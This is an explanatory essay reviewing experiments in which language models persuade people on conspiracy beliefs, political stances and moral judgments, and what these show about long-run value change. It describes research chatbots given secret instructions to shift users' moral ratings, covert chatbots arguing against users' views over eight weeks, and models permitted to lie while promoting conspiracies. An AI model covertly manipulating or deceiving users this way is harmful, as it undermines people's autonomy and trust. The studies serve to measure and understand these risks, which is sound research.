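# What short AI persuasion experiments can and cannot show about value change across generations

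## What a persuasion experiment measures and what generational value change is

A persuasion experiment randomly assigns people to a persuasive or a control message or conversation, then compares the groups' answers afterwards. In many recent experiments the persuader is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A participant chats with the model for around ten minutes, often about a political question, and then fills in a questionnaire. Answers usually shift, and a few research teams have found that part of the shift remained months later.

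Generational value change happens over decades. Over thirty years, for example, a society may come to give more weight to personal freedom or less to tradition. By then, many of the people who held the older priorities have died, and people born since the start have grown up with newer ones. A ten-minute chat differs from a thirty-year shift in length, in what changes, and in who changes. All three differences matter when someone uses the experiments to forecast how AI will affect a population's values.

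### The steps of a persuasion experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human persuaders who ranged from online crowd workers to world-champion debaters. Its main studies use the usual before-and-after design. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on three items scored from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. The persuasive chats lasted two to ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three items again.

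The result is the difference between groups, in percentage points. In the first two studies, people who had talked with an AI persuader ended on average 13.9 points closer to its position than people in the control group. A simple before-and-after comparison would be weaker evidence, because people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as reconsidering or reading the question more carefully. The control group's answers can shift for the same reasons, so subtracting its average change removes that shift from the result. Sometimes the shift is small. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the control group's first and second ratings correlated at .94, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position.

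The measured effect depends as much on the control conversation as on the persuasive one, because a randomized trial measures the difference between two conditions. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* makes this point about medical trials, and it applies equally here. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Their 13.9-point effect is therefore the difference between hearing an AI argue a case and chatting with an AI about something else. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group (a quarter of the sample) talked to a chatbot about travel, while the rest discussed a policy topic with one of six models and were encouraged to treat it as a discussion partner. Both control groups talked to a chatbot, so neither study compares people who live with chatbots to people who live without them.

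Some teams ask the question again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to their participants, and 2,782 people from the three studies of political attitudes rated their stances again, five to ten months after the conversation. For the conversations in this follow-up, the AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The retention share, the part of the immediate effect still measurable at the follow-up, was 14%. Studies with follow-ups also lose some participants between the start and the later measurement, which is called attrition.

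### What random assignment establishes

Statisticians describe the logic with potential outcomes. For each participant, imagine two second ratings: *Y*₁, the one she would give after the persuasive conversation, and *Y*₀, the one she would give after the control conversation. The effect on her is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Nobody can observe it, since she has only one of the two conversations. Researchers can estimate its average over a group, however:

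average effect = average of *Y*₁ − average of *Y*₀

The treatment group supplies the first average and the control group the second. This works only if the two groups would have answered alike under the same conditions. *Natural Experiments*, a review of methods in public health research, calls this exchangeability. People who choose to discuss vaccination with a chatbot probably differ in curiosity or worry from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of the chat. Assigning people to conversations at random makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and traits that nobody thought to measure.

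Randomization balances groups on average over many repetitions, but a single small study can still produce unequal groups, as *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* notes in summarizing a critique by Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing the groups' first ratings. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the four groups did not differ significantly before their conversations (p = .671) but did afterwards (p < .001).

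A sound experiment thus supports a narrow causal claim about the average effect of this conversation, with this model, on these participants, at this date. Changing any of these can change the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues had their models write messages of about 55 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly, the effect fell by 4.2 points. The participants were adults on a paid survey platform who had chosen to take part. The conversations took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and dealt with British policy questions current at the time.

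*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) points to the same sensitivity. It pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, and the gap between the two varied a good deal from study to study. Model, conversation design and subject area together accounted for about 82% of that variation, although twelve estimates are too few to make this breakdown reliable.

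The average also doesn't show who moved. An effect of 14 points could mean that everyone shifted by 14, or that half the participants shifted by 28 and the other half didn't shift at all. The difference matters for a forecast about decades, because a minority of converts might keep their new view and argue for it in a way that a slightly nudged majority would not.

*Randomised trials in context* presents Cartwright's wider point that a successful trial gives good evidence that a treatment worked for some of the people in it. The claim that it will work in another population needs further evidence. A society thirty years from now is very different from the population in a trial today, because it will have different people, AI systems and political questions.

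### Belief, opinion and value

The experiments and the long-run question also tend to concern different things. Suppose a false rumor spreads that a new vaccine causes infertility. If someone accepts the rumor as true, that is a belief. Her view on a particular question, such as whether the government should make vaccination compulsory, is an opinion, which psychologists usually call an attitude. The weight she gives to liberty against protection from harm is a value, a general standard of what matters that guides many opinions.

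The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes usually refer to specific ones. A person who puts liberty first will tend to show it on seat belts and drug laws as well as vaccines. Schwartz's influential model arranges values in a circle, in which neighbors share a motive and opposites conflict. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives freedom and security as an example of a conflicting pair, and cites experiments in which a change to one type of value moved its neighbors in the same direction and its opposites the other way. A real change in values should therefore produce a pattern across many questions, which a study of one policy stance cannot detect.

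The three levels do not always change together. A chatbot might convince our vaccine skeptic that the rumor is false, and she might then accept compulsory vaccination because the risk now looks small to her. Her belief and her opinion have changed, but she cares about liberty as much as before. Her neighbor may have trusted the vaccine all along and still oppose compulsion. Attacking a value can also change an opinion. Hanel and colleagues describe a study by Blankenship and others in which an attack on the value of equality shifted attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. An opinion rating alone therefore gives little indication of whether a value has changed.

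Even a direct question about values can miss changes over long periods. People in most countries rate equality as very important, but Hanel and colleagues report that when researchers asked for concrete examples, some people thought of treating all children the same, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of ending racism. A population could give "equality" the same score for thirty years while coming to mean something else by it.

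Most experiments with language models have measured outcomes at the lower levels. The studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled measured attitudes, intentions and behavior, but not values. One of the few experiments on something broader is *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which had 400 participants. Intellectual humility is, roughly, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong. A reflective dialogue with an AI raised it by a moderate amount (a standardized effect of 0.41), and the gain had not detectably faded after 14 days. This suggests that AI dialogue can change general dispositions. But intellectual humility is more a habit of thought than a ranking of what matters, and the follow-up covered only two weeks.

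### How the values of a population move

A cohort here means a group of people born in the same span of years. The demographer Norman Ryder, who made the concept central to the study of social change, preferred "cohort" to "generation". In *Cohort Analysis*, he pointed out that "generation" can also mean a length of time, an era, procreation or the relation of parent to child.

A population's values can change in three ways. The most obvious is that adults change their values. Hanel and colleagues mention that the 2008 financial crisis led young Europeans to put more weight on conservation values, which include security and tradition.

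The second is cohort replacement, in which older people die, younger people with different views take their place, and the average shifts even if no one changes their mind. Ryder called this turnover demographic metabolism. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985), a reprint of his 1965 essay, he argued that the yearly arrival of new cohorts may threaten a society's stability but gives it an opportunity to transform itself.

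Institutions and norms can also change around young and old alike. Ryder gave the example of schools, observing that as societies enter a period of persistent change, authority over raising children tends to pass from the family to the school. This places children among others their own age and widens the distance from their parents. A chatbot that helps with homework would be another such influence. Norms also affect adults, because they determine the consequences of holding an unpopular view.

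These routes usually operate together. Fosse found that tolerance of homosexuality rose steeply both within cohorts and from one cohort to the next, so adults were changing their views while cohort replacement continued. Researchers dispute how much each route contributes in general. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes most contemporary cultural change to cohort replacement, with attitudes to gay rights as a possible exception. Some researchers doubt that anyone can deliberately change a society's values. Manfredo and others hold that values are too deeply embedded in their social and ecological setting, though Hanel and colleagues, who cite them, note that this position has been challenged.

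Persuasion experiments address only part of the first route. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only participants aged 18 or over, so their sample did not include children forming their values for the first time. The experiments also miss changes in institutions and norms, because these affect the treatment and control groups equally and cancel out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's to isolate the effect of the conversation. If AI were altering what schools teach or what people feel free to say in public, both groups would be affected and the estimated effect could stay the same.

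Human values also influence AI systems, through training data, feedback and demand. When AI systems influence human values in turn, the process is called coevolution. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes a loop in which users' choices generate the data that developers use to train their models, and the models then shape users' preferences.

### Three views of the evidence

One view is that the experiments reveal lasting influence. Its supporters can cite the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still detected after a median of ten months, and *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported a drop in conspiracy belief that remained after two months. The journal *Science* has attached an expression of concern to that paper because of errors in its data and screening (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research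 Article*). The three researchers maintain that their corrected analysis gives substantially the same result.

Another view is that the measured effects are real but overstate AI's influence in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues give this view some support by conceding that a sustained 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The remaining view is that these experiments cannot measure value change across generations. They estimate how a given model affects a given adult while the rest of society stays the same, whereas value change over decades involves new cohorts, altered institutions, and AI systems that have changed along with their users. This view is compatible with AI's long-run influence being either small or large.

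## The case that one conversation can change a mind for months

The case for lasting influence starts with a dispute about why people keep false beliefs. Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling unusual. If that explanation is right, believers want to believe, and facts will do little to change their minds. Costello and colleagues suspected, more simply, that believers had rarely met counterevidence good enough to persuade them. Committed believers often know the details of a theory far better than the friends who argue with them. People may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal won't address everyone's.

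A language model can help with both problems because it can draw on an enormous amount of information and answer the specific reasons a person gives. Costello and colleagues therefore expected tailored evidence to shift even entrenched beliefs.

The researchers also had a reason to expect the change to last. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to emotional appeals or superficial cues about the speaker. Changes made through the central route tend to last longer. Someone who has revised a belief for reasons she accepts doesn't need a chatbot to keep reminding her, so a ten-minute conversation could affect what she believes long after it ends.

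### The conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American adults. Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who described no real conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below the midpoint.

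They then randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo and 40% to have a control conversation about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. In the treatment group, they gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and told it to argue the participant out of the belief. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

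Study 1 ran in January 2024 and had 774 participants in the published analysis. Belief fell by about 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27% of treated participants rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2% of controls. So most treated participants still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false, though with less confidence than before.

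The researchers contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from about −2.2 to 2.3, so close to 100% of the initial effect remained. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

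Study 1 began with questions about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have put some of those theories into participants' heads, so Study 2 left those questions out. The conversation still lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the control did. A further sample, from a survey supplier whose respondents pay less attention, showed a difference of 11 points. The immediate effect therefore appeared in three samples, but the two-month result comes from Study 1 alone.

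The results for entrenched beliefs are mixed. People who already believed nearly all of the 15 well-known theories still moved by about 9 points. Among participants who gave their theory the highest possible rating for importance to their worldview, the effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. This gives some reason for caution in applying these results to values, which are by definition among the things a person considers important.

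The effect extended beyond the theory under discussion. In Study 1, participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation. Average belief in the ones they had believed beforehand fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of about 5 points remained at two months. Treated participants in Study 2 also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join protests in support of the theory did not clearly change, but few had planned to join any. This spillover is the study's most relevant result for questions about values, because it suggests that some people became more skeptical of conspiracy theories in general.

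If evidence persuaded people, the conversations should have had little effect on those whose theory was true. A few participants (1.2%) had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and this differed significantly from the result for false theories, although the estimate for so small a group is very imprecise. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

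### The expression of concern and the corrected data

*Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in June 2026. Journals use these notices to warn readers about a problem they are still investigating, and they are not retractions. Phelan reports that the screening rules stated in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that a code-merging error added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made it difficult for readers to reproduce some of the published numbers.

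The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves. Costello declined to give details of their new analysis while the journal was reviewing it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

On September 29, 2026, the team replaced its public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected files contain 748 screened participants for Study 1 and 1,346 for Study 2. The revised abstract reports 2,044 believers who gave ratings both before and after the conversation, while the original reported 2,190 believers. The revised abstract still reports that belief dropped by about 20% and that the drop remained two months later. The corrected analysis of protest intentions, a secondary result, now uses only one of the two survey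 waves in Study 2.

Changes of this size are unlikely to overturn the main result. Study 1 lost a net 26 participants out of 774. Even if all 26 had been in the treatment group and had gone from complete belief to complete disbelief, they would have accounted for only about 6 points of the 16.8-point difference. But more people may have been added and removed than the net figure shows, and the figures in the previous section all come from the original paper, so the corrected values may differ somewhat. As of early October 2026, there was no public sign that *Science* had published a correction, so the journal's judgment of the new analysis remains unknown.

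### Replications and extensions

New data from other researchers can settle doubts about the study better than a reanalysis by the original team. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In his brief account, he mentioned neither sample sizes nor a follow-up, so it is better evidence that belief drops immediately than that the drop lasts.

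Other experiments have tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 among 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that belief also fell among people who thought the chatbot was a person, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing that the messenger is a machine. Both results fit the idea that people respond more to the arguments than to the novelty or authority of AI. They also imply that a well-informed and patient human could achieve something similar. AI's special contribution would then be that it can offer such a conversation to anyone at any hour.

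The original experiments mostly concerned old theories, for which a model can find decades of rebuttals. Very recent events are a harder test because even investigators know little about them. An early preprint, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, reported an experiment with 789 adults in the days after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024. The later journal article covers two experiments, one after that attempt and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the two experiments included 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about these events. Some had a conversation with a chatbot, some received a sheet of 15 facts with citations, and the rest had an unrelated chat.

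The chatbot lowered confidence in the theories by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat, roughly half the effect in the original experiments. The chatbot was still five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. When few facts were available, it spent more of the conversation on the danger of jumping to conclusions and the weakness of the participant's evidence.

A second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, also gave the researchers an unplanned chance to test whether a conversation changes how people judge new events. They surveyed their earlier participants about the second attempt, and those who had talked with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about it would be kept from the public. This is a harder test of persistence than asking an old question again, because the participants had never discussed the new event with the chatbot.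 But a similar follow-up after the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, so the finding needs another replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

Similar conversations have also weakened strongly partisan beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 presidential election. One version of the chatbot tailored its case to the information each participant had cited, and another to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the fraud claims more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claims were wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. The participants who had been surest of fraud moved most. This gives some support to the claim about entrenched beliefs, although people who start near the top of a scale also have the most room to move down.

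### Candidates and policies

Two large studies published in December 2025 applied the method to electoral politics. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in *Nature*, reports experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters about 10 points.

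In the other study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and his coauthors tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In one experiment, they contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

A month after a political conversation, more than half of the effect had gone, while two months after a conspiracy conversation, almost all of it remained. One possible explanation is that people hear political arguments from both sides every week, whereas few encounter a new defense of a conspiracy theory they believe. The conspiracy experiments also let participants choose the topic and state their own reasons, which may have made the rebuttal more memorable. No one has tested either explanation directly. Whatever the explanation,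 the conspiracy result is a poor guide to how long AI's influence lasts on publicly debated questions, which include many questions of value. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months, also concerned political questions.

### Experiments on moral judgment

Three experiments from 2026 come closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim of the three in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral the behavior was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the chats, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had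 secret instructions to shift the rating. The other four chats were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again after its chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had first rated the behavior above 5, and for a stricter view if the rating was below 5. Among the 47 participants who returned, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 of these participants had rated any of the discussed scenarios low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average rating for those scenarios rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 at the follow-up. The average for the neutral condition hardly changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence persisted and, judged by effect size, grew.

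The design weakens that conclusion, because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people give them a second time (regression to the mean). A student who rates a scenario 8 when she is in a bad mood will probably rate it lower next time, whether or not a chatbot has argued with her. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is the way they tend to drift anyway. The overall average for the neutral condition does not show this drift, because the falling high ratings and rising low ratings cancel out.

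Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and split the neutral scenarios into those with high and those with low first ratings. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings for scenarios discussed with the persuasive chatbot had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while the ratings that the persuasive chatbot had lowered stayed roughly where they were. The researchers read this stability as lasting persuasion. But the effect is the gap between the two conditions, and that gap narrowed where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the study does not show that it grew over time.

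In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used longer exchanges and a broader measure. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules such as never intentionally killing an innocent person. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being. In Study 1, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, exchanging an average of about 49 messages each, and gave a judgment after every discussion. Two weeks later, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

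The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so rules and consequences pull in different directions. In the other ten, a similar act would do more harm than good, and both ways of thinking reject it. Let *B* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the act would bring a greater good, and *N* the share that she rejects when it would not. Then:

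utilitarian inclination *U* = *N* − *B*

deontological inclination *D* = *B* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten beneficial ones has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The method can detect a rise in one inclination while the other stays the same, which a simple count of "yes" answers cannot. The formula for *D* divides by zero when *U* equals 1, so the researchers excluded the few people whose answers were entirely utilitarian.

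Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its reasoning. After the discussions, the 60 people who had talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the 64 who had talked with the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the difference was 0.53. Over the same period, the utilitarian group's lead on utilitarian inclination fell from 0.98 to 0.73. About two-fifths of the first difference and a quarter of the second had disappeared, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

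Study 1 also had no group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot, so the differences between its groups combine the effects of persuasion in two opposite directions. In addition, participants were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed at length two weeks earlier. Some may have remembered what they decided, which is hard to distinguish from a change in moral outlook.

Study 2 helps with both points. It randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Each chatbot again strengthened the matching inclination, this time by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations compared with the control group. Participants then read 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed with them, on subjects such as compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and firearms.

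People with stronger deontological inclinations were less likely to support new policies. The researchers' analysis linked the deontological chatbot, through its effect on these inclinations, to lower intentions to vote for each of the 11 proposals. They found no similar indirect link between the utilitarian chatbot and any of the proposals. Their explanation is that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to endorse a change that might break one, while people who weigh consequences can reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

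If this is right, an AI system could influence views on abortion or surveillance without mentioning either, by reasoning about other problems in a certain style. That would change people's general standards, which is where values operate. But the participants read the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, so the study cannot establish that this wider influence lasts. The statistical evidence that moral inclinations affect policy support is also weaker than the evidence for the chatbots' effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not assign their inclinations.

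### A measured change in values that soon faded

Of the three experiments, only *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a standard values questionnaire, one based on Schwartz's theory. The 200 participants, all American adults, read short portraits of other people and rated how similar each was to themselves from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that the scores reflected priorities rather than a habit of giving high ratings. They then compared personal focus, which combines openness to change with self-enhancement (such as success and power), with social focus, which combines conservation with concern for others.

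Each participant worked through three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. For each dilemma, they wrote advice to the person and then filled in a different third of the questionnaire. They handled the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the remaining 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

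People who talked with a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal focus than the readers did (about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. But the difference was close to zero by the next dilemma. Half of the participants finished the whole session in under 29 minutes.

Rahman and colleagues explain why the effect fades quickly by distinguishing a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a decision. A conversation about a job offer brings ambition to mind, but a different value takes its place when the person turns to the next problem. People who think the influence can last can reply that these models weren't trying to persuade anyone. They can also point to older research without AI that Rahman and colleagues cite, including a 30-minute intervention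 after which researchers could still detect effects on values four weeks later.

Two weeks after people discussed cases with a chatbot, Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues asked them about the same cases again and found changes. Rahman and colleagues instead used new questions and a new dilemma, and the change had disappeared within the hour. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most, but a conversation may have a lasting effect on the verdicts people reached in it and a much weaker one on their general priorities. It is also unclear whether any of these questionnaire shifts is a change of values.

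### From one mind to a population

People who hold this view usually also argue from scale. Teng and colleagues write that billions of people increasingly rely on chatbots, so even subtle effects could add up over time. Lyu and colleagues suggest that modest shifts in individuals could change the distribution of moral inclinations in a population. This reasoning is plausible, because if a single conversation can lower a belief by a fifth for two months, years of conversations on every subject might do much more.

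For the effects to add up, though, they have to persist through whatever people hear next. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some models argued against the theory, and others argued for it with permission to lie. Models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. This is reassuring for anyone worried about lies, but it also means that a change of mind may last two months partly because nobody has argued for the other side in the meantime.

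The conversations would also have to push people in a common direction, since opposite shifts may cancel out and leave the population's average unchanged. In most of these experiments the researchers chose the direction, but outside the laboratory it depends on how companies build their models and what users ask of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that simply telling models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. If most developers took such precautions, conversations about factual matters might on balance push people toward accurate beliefs. Accuracy gives less guidance on questions of value, such as how to weigh ambition against family.

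The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is the most relevant to those questions because it used popular commercial models in a balanced role similar to one many people give them. It found a shift in a common direction across three companies' models, which large-scale accumulation would require, but the shift was gone by the next task. The effects that lasted weeks or months came from models that researchers had set up to argue for a particular side.

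## The case that experiments overstate AI's influence in ordinary life

Researchers who doubt that AI is changing many minds mostly accept the results of the experiments. They agree that a language model can move someone by ten points in ten minutes, but they point out that the person was in a paid study and that a computer had assigned her to a conversation in which the model argued with her. In ordinary life, few people open a chatbot to have their politics challenged. Many want help with an email or a recipe, and they can close the window whenever they like.

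### Assigned and chosen exposure

In everyday use, unlike in an assigned conversation, a person's exposure to persuasion depends on her choices, such as what she asks a chatbot, how much of the answer she reads and when she stops. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion has examined attitude change under forced exposure.

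The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) applies this division to chatbots. For a whole population, it implies roughly:

average change = share of people who receive the message × average change among those people

In the usual experiment, nearly all participants talk with the AI, and researchers measure only how much the conversation changes their views. Outside the laboratory, the share of people who engage can be very small. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political said that the firm had sent over 3 million text messages during the midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents, or about 12 per thousand messages. If every message had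 gone to a different person, and every conversation had moved the voter by 10 points, the average change among everyone the firm texted would have been about 0.12 points. Voters who reply to a campaign's text probably also differ from those who ignore it, so an effect measured on paid participants may not apply to them.

David Rand, one of the researchers behind the conspiracy experiments, accepts this point. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he notes that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is a high bar. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes this the center of his argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to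 Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, adds a reason to expect attention to stay scarce. Most people follow little political news, and the preprint predicts that this will continue even if AI use becomes widespread.

Some evidence suggests that attention is easier to keep than to get. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Many people were apparently happy to keep discussing politics with an AI once they had started.

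Scarce attention also limits television ads and door-to-door canvassing. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. AI could therefore have a small effect on the public and still cost less per persuaded voter than the methods campaigns use now.

### The search for effects in the real world

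Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further than Simon. He accepts that the best models now out-persuade the best human persuaders in studies. But he argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to this technology, its effects should be visible in the world, and he finds no evidence of them. He concludes that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in real life.

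The American midterm elections of November 2026 seem to support him. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, sponsors spent over $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Most of the ads were Republican, but the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Foreign influence campaigns struggled to find an audience. For instance, three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles.

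But an election result is a weak test, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads, and an effect of a point or two could easily go unnoticed in a landslide. The ads were also one-way messages that often showed absurd scenes, so we can infer little from their failure about conversations with a well-informed model. A political scientist interviewed by CNA also cautioned that some foreign operations may not have been discovered yet. A better test would be to observe people as they ordinarily use AI and compare them with a control group.

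### The eight-week field experiment

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported such a test on November 26, nine days after Tadepalli's post. He preregistered the experiment, meaning that he recorded its plan in advance, and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

- A custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
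- An unmodified chatbot.
- An unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the overt conversation a shift of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into overt persuasion.

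Testing both kinds of persuasion in one experiment makes the comparison much more convincing, because the overt conversation shows that people can change their minds about this policy. If Kalla had tested only the covert chatbot, a skeptic could have attributed the small effect to the choice of policy. The small effect also doesn't mean that Kalla considers the models weak persuaders. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models outperformed standard campaign ads.

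If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations. The covert effect would then be compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.12. Adjusting for participants' initial views would narrow that range. Even 0.12 is only a third of the overt effect, so the covert effect would be much smaller than the overt one anywhere in the range.

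#### Rare exposure or weak arguments

The covert effect could be small because the policy rarely came up, or because covert arguments don't work well. The group's average includes anyone whose conversations never touched on the policy. If a covert argument was as effective as the overt conversation for each person who encountered one, the average of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of the group did (0.034 / 0.36). If most participants discussed the policy several times, the covert arguments must have been very weak.

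These explanations lead to different forecasts. If limited exposure held back AI's influence, that influence would grow as people discussed more subjects with chatbots, but it would grow much less if covert arguments are weak.

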